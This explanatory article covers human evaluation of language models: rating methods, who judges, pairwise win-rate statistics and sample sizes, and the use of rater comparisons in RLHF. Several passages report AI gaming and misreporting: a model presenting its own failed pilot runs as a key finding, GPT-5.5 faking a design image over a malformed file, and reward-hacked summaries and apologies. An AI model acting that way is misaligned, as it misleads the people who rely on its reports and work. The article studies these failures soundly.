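# Human evaluation of language models: why developers still rely on it, what it costs and how it is done

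## What is human evaluation of a language model?

Human evaluation of a language model means having people judge what the model writes or does. They may rate its answers, compare them with another model's, or work with it for a while and report how it went. Companies that train models use these judgments alongside automatic tests because many requests have no single correct answer that a program could check.

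A language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce more text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the program works through examples during training, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. The text a person gives the model is called a prompt, and the text the model returns is called a response.

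Post-training turns this raw model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty update to ChatGPT, describes the steps. The company first trains the raw model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then has the model answer prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. The result is a candidate model, a version the developer is considering for release.

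To test a candidate model, developers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program scores automatically, usually against known answers. Benchmarks work well for closed questions. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, gives the examples of naming the capital of France and writing code that must pass a set of tests.

Suppose a small supplier has to tell a client that an order will arrive two weeks late, and asks a model for help with the email. Reply A is four plain sentences with an apology and the new date. Reply B is three times as long, much warmer, and offers the client 10% off, which the supplier never mentioned. Many different emails would do the job, so a program that compared each reply with a single reference email would mark down good replies for being different. People won't all agree on which reply is better either. *Artificial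 Hivemind* (2025) collected many people's ratings of alternative responses to the same open-ended requests, and on some pairs opinion split almost evenly across the available options. Such disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has made a mistake.

### Ways of asking for a judgment

The simplest method is to have a rater (anyone whom the evaluator asks to judge output) give each reply a number. On a scale from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, A and B might both get a 4. But raters use the scale differently, so a reply that gets a 4 from one might get a 3 from another, and the step from 3 to 4 need not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Evaluators try to make scores more consistent by describing what the numbers mean. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a study of machine translation at Google, used a scale on which 6 meant perfect meaning and grammar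 and 0 meant nonsense. Even with these descriptions, crowdworkers gave ten sets of English-to-German translations average scores between 4.85 and 5.31, while professional translators using the same scale and texts gave averages from 3.32 to 5.16.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater doesn't give scores but sees A and B side by side and says which is better, or calls a tie if the rules allow one. The method goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can put an absolute value on one of them. The evaluator doesn't learn the reason for the rater's choice, though. A vote for A could mean that the rater disliked the discount, or only that B was too long.

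A rubric is a written list of criteria that the rater scores separately, so the scores show why one reply did better than another. For the email, the criteria might be that the reply gives the new date, apologises, promises nothing that the supplier didn't mention, and stays short. A meets all four and B meets two. But a rubric covers only what its writer thought of in advance. B earns no credit for its warmth here, even if that warmth is what would keep the client.

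*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested pairwise comparisons against rubric scoring on 30 legal tasks. A model wrote answers to each task at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers judged them both ways. Rankings from the pairwise comparisons came close to the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation), while rankings from the rubrics reached only 0.150. Single pairwise judgments matched the intended order only about 67% of the time, against 54% for rubric scores, so much of the strength of the pairwise rankings came from pooling many judgments. The pairwise comparisons also took less than half as long as rubric scoring.

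This study covers only one profession and one set of rubrics, and "quality" here means whatever the researchers' prompts changed, though a lawyer with more than 30 years of practice thought the differences were realistic. The 2026 review is more favorable to rubrics because it finds that narrower questions often make ratings more consistent. Both findings can be true, since raters may agree on every item in a list and still miss what makes one document better than another.

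A model can meet most of the items in a rubric and still produce unacceptable work. Epoch AI, a research group, tried models on its own staff's tasks and graded the results on the items it would use for an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the items on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work. The models may have met mainly the easier items. One of them ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so tight that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the standard for employees.

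Marking individual errors is slower and more detailed. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, professional translators highlighted each error and labelled its type and severity. A major error added 5 points, a minor one 1, a trivial punctuation error 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyse 25, so a lower total is better. In the email example, B's unauthorised discount is a major error, its gushing opening a minor one and its stray comma a trivial one, for a total of 6.1. If A's only fault is a curt ending, it scores 1. These totals depend on the weights. The researchers tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5, which gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. The method gives no credit for a reply's strengths, so a lifeless email without mistakes gets zero, the best possible score.

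Raters who work in any of these ways read a finished text, whereas people who use an assistant can reply to it. The supplier, for example, can tell the model to drop the discount and see whether it does so without spoiling the rest. Some evaluations try to capture this by letting people talk freely with a model before they judge it. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to chat with two unnamed models at once, on any topic. Participants wrote at least three messages, each sent to both models, then chose a winner or a tie on task performance, communication style, the flow of the interaction, trust (together with ethics and safety), and overall.

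A model could rank differently on the separate verdicts. Grok 3, a model from 2025, came second of 28 on task performance but eighth on style. Participants called a tie 10% of the time on the overall question and 65% of the time on trust, probably because a short chat on a harmless topic seldom gives anyone grounds to trust one model more than the other. Sending the same message to both models keeps the comparison fair but makes the conversation less realistic, since a follow-up that suits one model's reply may fit the other's badly.

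### Who does the judging

Crowdworkers, people recruited online for short paid tasks, are plentiful and can say which email is clearer or which they would rather receive. They do worse when the judgment requires knowledge they lack. In an annual translation contest that Freitag and colleagues later re-examined, crowdworkers ranked a human translation from Chinese last of nine entries. When professional translators marked the errors in ten entries, the same translation came second, behind only another human one. Part of this very large gap may come from the method, because the crowdworkers compared each text with a reference translation rather than the Chinese original.

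Subject experts such as doctors and lawyers can catch a dangerous omission in an answer that a layperson would find fluent and reassuring. But they are scarce and expensive, and they disagree among themselves. They also often need the right tools as well as the knowledge. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that GPT-5.5 had faked with an image generator in a test of freelance work. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was a malformed block, which a judge could discover only by opening the file. An expert would add little when judging the supplier's email, unless the delay breaks a contract.

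Employees of the developer know how the model is supposed to behave. At OpenAI, experienced staff spend time with each new model before launch, doing unscripted spot checks that rely partly on taste, which the company calls "vibe checks". They may notice a problem with the model's tone before any test detects it. But there are few of them, and they know the product too well to react as a newcomer would.

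Only users know what they wanted. The supplier, for example, knows the client and can tell at once whether B sounds absurd. Users are well placed to judge whether a reply is useful or pleasant, but they are poor judges of facts they came to the model to learn. They can also reward the wrong qualities. OpenAI found that feedback from its users sometimes favours more agreeable responses. Raters of every kind get tired and are influenced by things like the order in which they see the replies.

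### The output and the person using it

An evaluation can judge the email itself or find out what the supplier achieves with it. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 19 people who build products on language models, calls the first kind of evaluation intrinsic and the second extrinsic. An extrinsic test of the email might record how long the supplier took to get it sent, how much rewriting it needed, or whether the client kept the order.

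The results can differ. Raters may prefer B for its warmth, while suppliers who use B spend longer cutting it down. Even tests that closely resemble real business mostly measure the quality of the output. In the freelance test above, human evaluators decide whether a model's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. By July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, had managed this on 15.8% of projects. The test doesn't measure what happens when a client tries to use the work.

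The difference matters most for a directly used model, one whose output a person reads or acts on, such as a chat assistant or a coding agent. If a model sorts invoices inside another system, an evaluator can check its labels against the correct ones without considering a reader. The effect of an assistant's output, however, depends on how someone reads it. A supplier who reads B carefully will delete the discount in a few seconds, but one who skims it will promise a client 10% off. A score based only on the text would be the same in both cases.

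Evaluators of a language model also have to test readers' understanding, trust and satisfaction. Readers can trust a model too much as well as too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can encourage "automation bias", a tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. Evaluators need to measure satisfaction separately from correctness, because a user can be delighted with a wrong answer. The same report describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, partly because the tests miss the full complexity of real tasks.

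### From machine translation to chat assistants

People were judging machine-written text long before there were chatbots. The ALPAC report of 1966, on machine translation, already had a procedure for rating translations on how intelligible they were and how faithful to the original. Such ratings took weeks or months, while developers were changing their systems daily. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed a cheap stand-in that counts how many words and short phrases a translation shares with translations by humans. Each word earns credit only as often as it occurs in a reference, so "the the the the the the the" scores 2 out of 7 against "The cat is on the mat". The full score combines the matches for runs of one to four words, $p_1$ to $p_4$, with a penalty $BP$ for translations that are too short:

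$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

$BP$ is 1 if the translation is longer than the references. Otherwise it is $e^{1-r/c}$, where $r$ is the length of the references and $c$ is the length of the translation.

The team at IBM checked BLEU against the judgments of 20 people, who rated translations by three programs and two humans from 1 to 5. BLEU ranked the five in the same order as the judges did. The choice of judges affected the ratings. Ten native English speakers, who rated only how well the text read, clearly preferred one human translator to the other. Ten native Chinese speakers showed no clear preference between the two, probably because they paid more attention to meaning.

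Similar overlap scores, such as ROUGE, became standard for summaries. Human ratings remained the standard for judging all these scores, although by 2021 the ratings' own reliability was in doubt. Freitag and colleagues found that some newer automatic scores agreed with professional translators better than crowdworkers did. Chat assistants then made word overlap much less useful. Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues note in *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) that overlap tracks people's preferences only weakly in open-ended dialogue, since two helpful replies may share hardly any words. Developers turned to asking people directly which response they preferred. Petrova and colleagues trace that shift to work in 2022 that trained models on human feedback, and to Chatbot Arena, a site that from 2023 let the public compare models in live conversations.

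## How is a comparison between two models run, and how many judgments does it need?

Suppose a developer thinks its candidate model writes better business emails than its current one. It can test this by running pairwise comparisons of the two models' emails and counting the votes. The count will be misleading if the prompts don't resemble what users ask, if raters can tell which model wrote which email, or if there are too few votes to separate a real difference from luck. Most of the effort goes into preventing these problems, much of it before anyone votes.

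### Choosing the prompts and generating the replies

The evaluator first writes a plan that states what "better" means, how many comparisons to collect, how to treat ties and how to analyse the votes. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend writing the plan before collecting any data. Someone who has already seen the votes can usually find a way to count them that favours the new model.

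The prompts should resemble what users will ask, in roughly the same proportions. An evaluator can sample them from real requests or write them to fit a list of task types. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta worked from a list of task types and collected about 7,000 prompts covering reasoning, coding, English and three other languages. Meta kept the prompts from the teams building the model, who might otherwise have tuned it to them.

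Using a short, fixed list of prompts can reduce the number of judgments needed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) compared votes from Chatbot Arena, where users type whatever they like, with votes on MT-Bench, a curated set of tasks. For the same pairs of models, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt in the Arena as on MT-Bench. Lee argues that curated prompts therefore reveal differences with fewer votes. The paper's figures only partly support this, since the median gap between two models was slightly smaller on MT-Bench, and smaller gaps take more votes to detect. A model that wins on a curated list also may not win on the prompts users actually write.

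Both models then answer every prompt with the same standing instructions (the "system prompt"), length limit and tools, since these settings can affect the result. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta examined how the system prompt affected ChatGPT's results, and warned that a cap on reply length might have hurt its own model. In a conversation, some model also has to write the earlier replies, and its style may favor one of the two being compared. Meta's raters built their test conversations in four ways: with ChatGPT, with Llama 2, with the two alternating, and with whichever gave the better reply at each turn.

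A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the evaluator should take the first reply rather than choose among several. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues instead generated 20 replies from each of four models and showed raters one of each model's best and one of its worst. GPT-4 came top under every scoring method, mainly because its two replies were close in quality, while the other models' weak replies lowered their averages. The selection made sense for a study of evaluation methods, but an average of best and worst doesn't reflect what a user would experience.

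### Collecting the votes

Software hides the models' names and decides at random, separately for each prompt, which reply goes on the left. If raters had no real preference but chose the left-hand reply 55% of the time, a new model that was always on the left would appear to win 55 to 45. Randomizing the sides makes this habit help both models equally often. Hiding the names also requires checking the replies, since a model may mention the company that made it.

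A comparison can be run in a shared spreadsheet. For *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), researchers listed 60 scenarios, each with two anonymous responses in random order, and raters typed A or B to choose a response, or C for a tie.

The instructions have to say what raters are judging. If raters comparing two emails are asked only "Which is better?", each has to decide whether an unrequested discount matters more than a warm tone. "Which email would you send to this client as it stands?" is clearer. Raters then practise on examples and discuss the ones they disagree about. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) spent three weeks training the people who would classify papers for *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, a survey of how researchers run human evaluations. The trainees reached 73% agreement.

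Evaluators also include check items to find raters who aren't paying attention. One reply might answer a different question, or an earlier pair might reappear with the sides swapped. Evaluators should set the pass mark before looking at the votes, or they may be tempted to exclude raters who preferred the "wrong" model. Short sessions also help raters stay attentive. Popp's pairwise participants had to compare all 28 pairs of eight similar texts on a long list of qualities. Three of the five called the work tedious or exhausting, and some participants began to skim.

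Finally, the evaluator spreads the pairs evenly over many raters. If a platform doesn't limit how many pairs each person can rate, a few fast workers can supply most of the votes, and the result then depends heavily on their tastes. In *Command A* (2025), the developer Cohere used about 65 raters for each comparison of 800 prompts. The raters scored each reply from 1 to 5 and could mark common faults. They then said which reply was better and whether it was much or slightly better, or called a tie. Giving strong preferences more weight than slight ones didn't change the ranking of the models, but Cohere found that the finer scale made raters more confident in their choices.

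### Turning votes into a win rate

Suppose that, in 200 comparisons, the new model wins 90, loses 70 and ties 40. Cohere counts each tie as half a win:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

Counting each tie as half a win gives $(90 + 20)/200 = 55\%$. *ActReview* (2026) uses the same rule, while *Pseudo-Deliberation* and Lee leave ties out, which gives $90/160 = 56\%$. Dividing the wins by all 200 comparisons would give 45% and make the model that won more often look like the loser. A win rate therefore means little unless the evaluator reports the rule and the number of ties. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) also let raters answer "both fail", which separates ties between good replies from ties between useless ones.

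The win rate also needs a margin of error. With ties left out, the standard error for a win rate $p$ from $n$ independent votes is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 90 wins in 160 votes, the win rate is 56% and its standard error is about 3.9 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or 7.7 points, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 64%. The developer can't conclude that the new model is better, because the range includes 50%, or that the models are equally good, because a true rate of 60% would also fit these votes well.

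### How many comparisons are enough

The evaluator can avoid such an inconclusive result by working out the number of votes in advance. This requires a decision about the smallest win rate worth detecting, and about two kinds of error. By convention, the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference between equally good models. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, and the usual minimum is 80%. For a true win rate $p$, the number of votes is then

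$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The formula gives about 194 votes for a true win rate of 60%, 783 for 55% and 4,900 for 52%. Halving the gap between the true rate and 50% roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. With 783 votes, the new model would seldom win more than 53.5% of them by chance if the two models were equally good, so the evaluator declares it better if it wins at least that share. A model with a true win rate of 55% will reach 53.5% in about 80% of studies.

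These figures don't include ties. If raters call a tie on a fifth of the pairs, it takes about 980 comparisons to get 783 votes that pick a winner. A 90% chance of detecting the difference (90% power) takes about a third more votes. Lee approximates the total as $n = 2.63/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the gap from 50%. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used language models as judges, reports a similar calculation, in which detecting a 65% win rate with 90% power takes 114 observations.

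Lee suggests estimating the gap between the models from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In one example, a pilot of 50 votes gives a win rate of 56%, which implies a full study of about 731 votes. But the margin of error on 50 votes is nearly 14 points either way, so the true rate could be 60%, which would need about 260 votes, or 52%, which would need more than 6,500. A pilot can show that one model is winning easily, but it gives a poor estimate of a small gap. For a release decision, the developer would do better to base the study's size on the win rate that would justify replacing the old model.

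Many contests aren't close. Lee looked at 34 pairs of models from an early set of Arena votes, where each pair had at least 200 votes, excluding ties. In the median pair, the better model won 82% of the time, and 26 votes would have been enough to detect that with 90% power. But six pairs were within 10 percentage points of even, and a typical pair among those needed about 500 votes. When a developer compares a candidate with its predecessor, the contest will probably be close.

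Dividing the votes by type of task makes the problem worse. Meta's 7,000 prompts for Llama 3 covered nine categories, or about 780 each if divided evenly. In nearly all the categories, the difference between Llama 3 and GPT-4 was within the margin of error. Few evaluators can collect even that many judgments when the work is complex. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional tasks, a single comparison took an expert more than an hour.

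### Several judgments on one prompt

If three raters judge each pair, 261 prompts produce 783 votes, but these contain less information than 783 votes on separate prompts. When the new model writes an unusually good email, all three raters will tend to vote for it. The second and third votes help confirm that this email was better, but they don't show how the model would do on the next request.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If $m$ raters judge each prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between votes on the same prompt, the evaluator has to multiply the number of votes by

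$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With three raters per prompt and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is $1 + 2 \times 0.4 = 1.8$, which raises the number of votes needed from 783 to about 1,410, spread over 470 prompts. An evaluator who stops at 783 votes on 261 prompts has the equivalent of 435 independent votes, and the chance of detecting a true rate of 55% drops from 80% to about 55%. At this correlation, votes on a single prompt can never provide more information than 2.5 votes on separate prompts, however many raters are added.

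Experiments with real ratings also favor judging more items once over judging fewer items repeatedly. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, collected three judgments on each of several hundred summaries and simulated smaller studies by sampling from them. For the same number of judgments, studies with one judgment per summary came at least as close to the full results as studies with repeats, and usually closer. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, ran similar simulations on nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments. They also recommend one rating per item when the budget is fixed, with equal workloads for all raters.

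Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) give the opposite advice in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They simulated tests on comments and conversations that many people had rated for safety or offensiveness, and some of their measures worked best with 40 to 100 raters per item. But they were testing how closely a model's labels matched human labels, and several of their measures depended on how opinion was divided on each item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that the best split between items and raters depends on the measure. An evaluator who wants to know which model people prefer on average should generally spend the budget on more prompts, but measuring how people divide over a sensitive reply requires many raters on that reply.

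Votes from the same rater are also related, and ignoring this can do more harm. Steen and Markert simulated studies of equally good systems with 100 documents and three judgments per summary. When the same three people judged everything, a standard test that treated their judgments as independent found a false difference in about 40% of trials, when it should have done so in 5%. The test counted one person's taste, repeated across 100 documents, as 100 separate pieces of evidence. Even with 60 raters, the error rate was about 8%. The simulation used scores from 1 to 7, so the figures for pairwise votes may differ, but the same problem can occur.

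One remedy is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much results vary between raters and between prompts and widens the margin of error accordingly. Another is to design the study in blocks, as Steen and Markert did when they divided their 100 documents into 20 blocks of five and gave each block its own three raters. Averaging within each block produces 20 independent results, so a simple statistical test is enough.

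### Measuring agreement

Repeated judgments are still useful for measuring inter-rater agreement, and a sample of them is enough. For *PresenceBench* (2026), two raters shared out about 600 pairs, with a second rating on 20% of them. (With only two raters, of course, the overall result leans heavily on two people's tastes.)

The simplest measure is the share of pairs on which two raters agree. But raters who voted without reading would also agree fairly often, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

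$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that, in 100 comparisons, both raters choose A in 45 and both choose B in 30. In 15 of the rest only the first rater chooses A, and in the other 10 only the second does. Observed agreement is 75%. The first rater chose A 60 times and the second 55 times. If they had voted at those rates without reading, they would both have chosen A in $0.60 \times 0.55 = 33\%$ of cases and both chosen B in $0.40 \times 0.45 = 18\%$, for a chance agreement of 51%. So

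$$\kappa = \frac{0.75 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.49$$

The raters' kappa was about 0.5, which means they achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when one model is much better. Suppose both raters choose A in 70 comparisons and B in only 5, and their disagreements split 15 to 10 as before. They still agree 75% of the time, but chance agreement is now 71%, and kappa drops to 0.14, so it helps to report raw agreement as well. Agreement figures from different studies are hard to compare. Experts in *GDPval* agreed 71% of the time and raters in *ActReview* 93%, but these are raw percentages, which include chance agreement. *PresenceBench* corrected for chance with a method other than kappa.

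A win rate can still be useful when raters often disagree. In Steen and Markert's study, agreement on individual summaries was low, but when they split the data into halves with different raters and documents, the systems' average scores correlated at 0.91 or higher between the halves. Individual differences largely cancel out over many judgments, but a bias that most raters share remains.

In *From Normative Frameworks*, three raters judged every pair, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.142). The researchers pooled all the votes to calculate win rates and margins of error. If the correlation between votes on the same prompt was about as low as kappa, the design effect was about 1.3, so pooling made the margins of error only slightly too small. The use of only three raters is a bigger concern.

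### The faults that most often spoil a study

The most common fault is probably collecting too few judgments. Card and colleagues examined 41 papers from a 2019 conference and found that 69% of the experiments used 100 items or fewer, most often with three raters per item. In their simulations, when ratings varied as much as they did in most of the datasets studied, an experiment of that size could reliably detect only a large difference, about 0.8 points or more on a 5-point scale.

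Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. With 100 votes, a win rate has to reach about 60% to count as statistically significant. If the true rate is 55%, about one study in six reaches that threshold, and each of those studies reports at least twice the real lead.

Practice had changed little by 2025. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to judge longer texts. The median study had three raters and 170 samples. If each sample were a separate pairwise vote, 170 would be enough to detect a true win rate of about 61% with 80% power. None of the papers had used a power calculation to choose its sample size, and only 9% reported statistics such as margins of error. Mei and colleagues counted what papers reported, so some researchers may have been more careful than their papers show.

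Treating a few raters' votes as independent is arguably worse than collecting too few votes, because it produces false winners rather than just inconclusive results. Automatic tests have a similar problem when their questions are related. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that accounting for related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks.

Testing many categories also produces false winners. Comparing two equally good models in 20 separate categories gives about a 64% chance of at least one "significant" difference. *evalci* (2026), a software tool for comparing models, corrects for this by counting every comparison the evaluator ran, including any the evaluator might prefer not to report.

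Careless raters mostly make real differences between models harder to detect. If a fifth of the votes are random, a true win rate of 55% looks like 54%, and the number of votes needed rises from 783 to about 1,220. Yet only 6% of the papers in Mei's survey reported filtering out bad data, and only about half included the raters' instructions.

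## How do developers use human judgment while a model is being trained?

Developers use pairwise comparisons to train models as well as to test finished ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they turn raters' choices into a reward signal, a score that makes some kinds of reply more likely and others less likely.

### The training loop

Raters first compare replies to the same prompts. They can't do this for every reply, because a model writes huge numbers of them during training. Collecting human feedback at that pace would cost too much, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. The developer instead uses the raters' choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score $r$. The gap between two scores corresponds to the chance that a rater would prefer the first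 reply:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives the supplier's plain email A a score of 1.5 and email B, which offers an unauthorised discount, a score of 0.5, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks A. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The developer then trains the language model against the reward model, which supplies the scores during post-training. The final reward $R$ usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

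$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the same probability for the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.05$, a reply that has become ten times as likely as before loses about 0.12 points.

In the last step, people compare the new model's replies with those of an older model or with text written by humans. Ideally, these raters aren't the people who supplied the training comparisons, since the reward model may have picked up that group's quirks. The developer can then collect comparisons of the new model's replies and repeat the process.

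### Why people have to check the result

A reward model imitates its raters imperfectly, and a language model trained with it can learn to exploit its mistakes. The best-known demonstration is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), for which OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts in a sentence or two. The method worked well at first. Raters preferred the summaries of a small model trained this way to the post authors' own 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned from examples.

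The team then tested how far this training could go by training several versions of the summariser, each with a different penalty strength, against an earlier reward model built from about 47,000 comparisons. Raters compared every version's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with heavier optimisation the reward model's predicted preference kept rising while the raters' actual preference fell.

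The most heavily optimised version summarised a post about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???". Its summaries of unrelated posts repeated the phrase about a compromise, and many ended with "pls halp". Anyone who read a few of these summaries would have seen the problem, but a developer who looked only at the reward score would have chosen this version as the best.

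Later researchers measured the effect more exactly by letting a model stand in for the people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained other reward models on those labels. One way to optimise against a reward model is to generate $n$ replies and keep the one with the highest score. With this method, the true score followed the curve

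$$R_{\text{true}} = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected replies have moved from the starting model's usual output, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at $d = a/2b$. At twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared, and beyond it the replies are worse than the starting model's. Larger reward models held up better, and so did those trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

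Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a newer 70-billion-parameter model in the role of the people and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted distance from the starting model (the square of $d$ above). Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, more optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. Extra comparisons also bring sharply diminishing returns. Taken at face value, the formula implies that going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 22%.

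These two studies show how one model's scores drift from another's. They can't show when the raters themselves choose badly, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Stiennon and colleagues used real people, but they studied only short summaries by models that are now very old.

Training on an imperfect reward model doesn't always lower real quality. A reward model that scores every reply one point too high does no damage, because the ranking stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives this example and cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which optimising an imperfect reward can lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by recovery. Meta checked whether reward and preference diverged while it trained Llama 2 and found no divergence, possibly because it kept updating the reward model.

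But developers can't easily predict which pattern a training run will follow. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The language model apologised persistently, and the training collapsed.

### What developers ask raters to do

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, and had them rank four to nine replies at a time. The rankings used to train the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine replies produces 36 pairs and is much faster than comparing each pair separately. But pairs from one prompt are closely related, and the reward model fit its training examples too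 closely when the team shuffled all the pairs together. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt at once.

To check the finished model, raters compared its replies with a baseline, scored them from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply made up facts. The prompts came from customers whose requests OpenAI hadn't used in training. A second group of raters, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group did. The reward models predicted the choices of new raters almost as accurately (70%) as those of the raters they had learned from (72%).

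Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2*. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between two replies, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta gave them separate instructions for helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model for each. Using these ratings, Meta found that the helpfulness reward model predicted the rater's choice on 81% of the pairs with a significant difference, but on only 55% of those with a negligible one. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta reports discarding pairs of similar replies and letting raters edit the reply they preferred to improve it.

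Nvidia published its rating protocol with the open dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Three to five raters judged each pair of replies on a six-step scale, or rejected both replies as invalid. Before training reward models, Nvidia dropped every pair that any rater had rejected. For each remaining pair, it kept the three judgments that agreed most closely. This reduces noise in the labels but also removes some genuine disagreement.

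Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one judgment per pair so they could cover more pairs, even though the majority view of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater.

### Why old judgments go stale

A reward model is most reliable on replies like the ones its raters compared, but training changes the language model's replies. Suppose the early comparisons mostly involved emails that were too curt, so raters usually chose the longer one. The reward model may keep rewarding length after the language model has started writing too much, because no rater has yet compared two overlong emails. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar bias toward length in summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, human raters preferred the new version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

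Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches and gathered new ones from the latest version before each round of training because, it warned, a reward model's accuracy can otherwise drop quickly. Old comparisons still had some use, and Meta kept open datasets about other models' replies in the training data without seeing any harm. When it trained Llama 3 directly on comparisons, without a reward model in between, it relied mainly on the latest batches. Nvidia's dataset contains replies from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so it probably contains little information about the faults of models in late 2026.

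*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review, calls this mismatch a major bottleneck and recommends collecting preferences during training, focusing on the most informative comparisons. But fresh feedback has diminishing returns too. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds a gain proportional to $\log k$. Going from four rounds to eight would help only as much as going from one to two, but would require four extra rounds of human judgments instead of one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that gains also shrank in experiments with repeated retraining.

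### Choosing which versions people see

Training produces more versions than a developer can afford to show to raters. Meta first compared versions of Llama 2 by their reward scores, which was quick and cheap, and sent only the major ones to people. Three raters then judged the replies to each of about 4,000 prompts. This kind of screening can discard a version that people would have liked because the reward model scored it too low.

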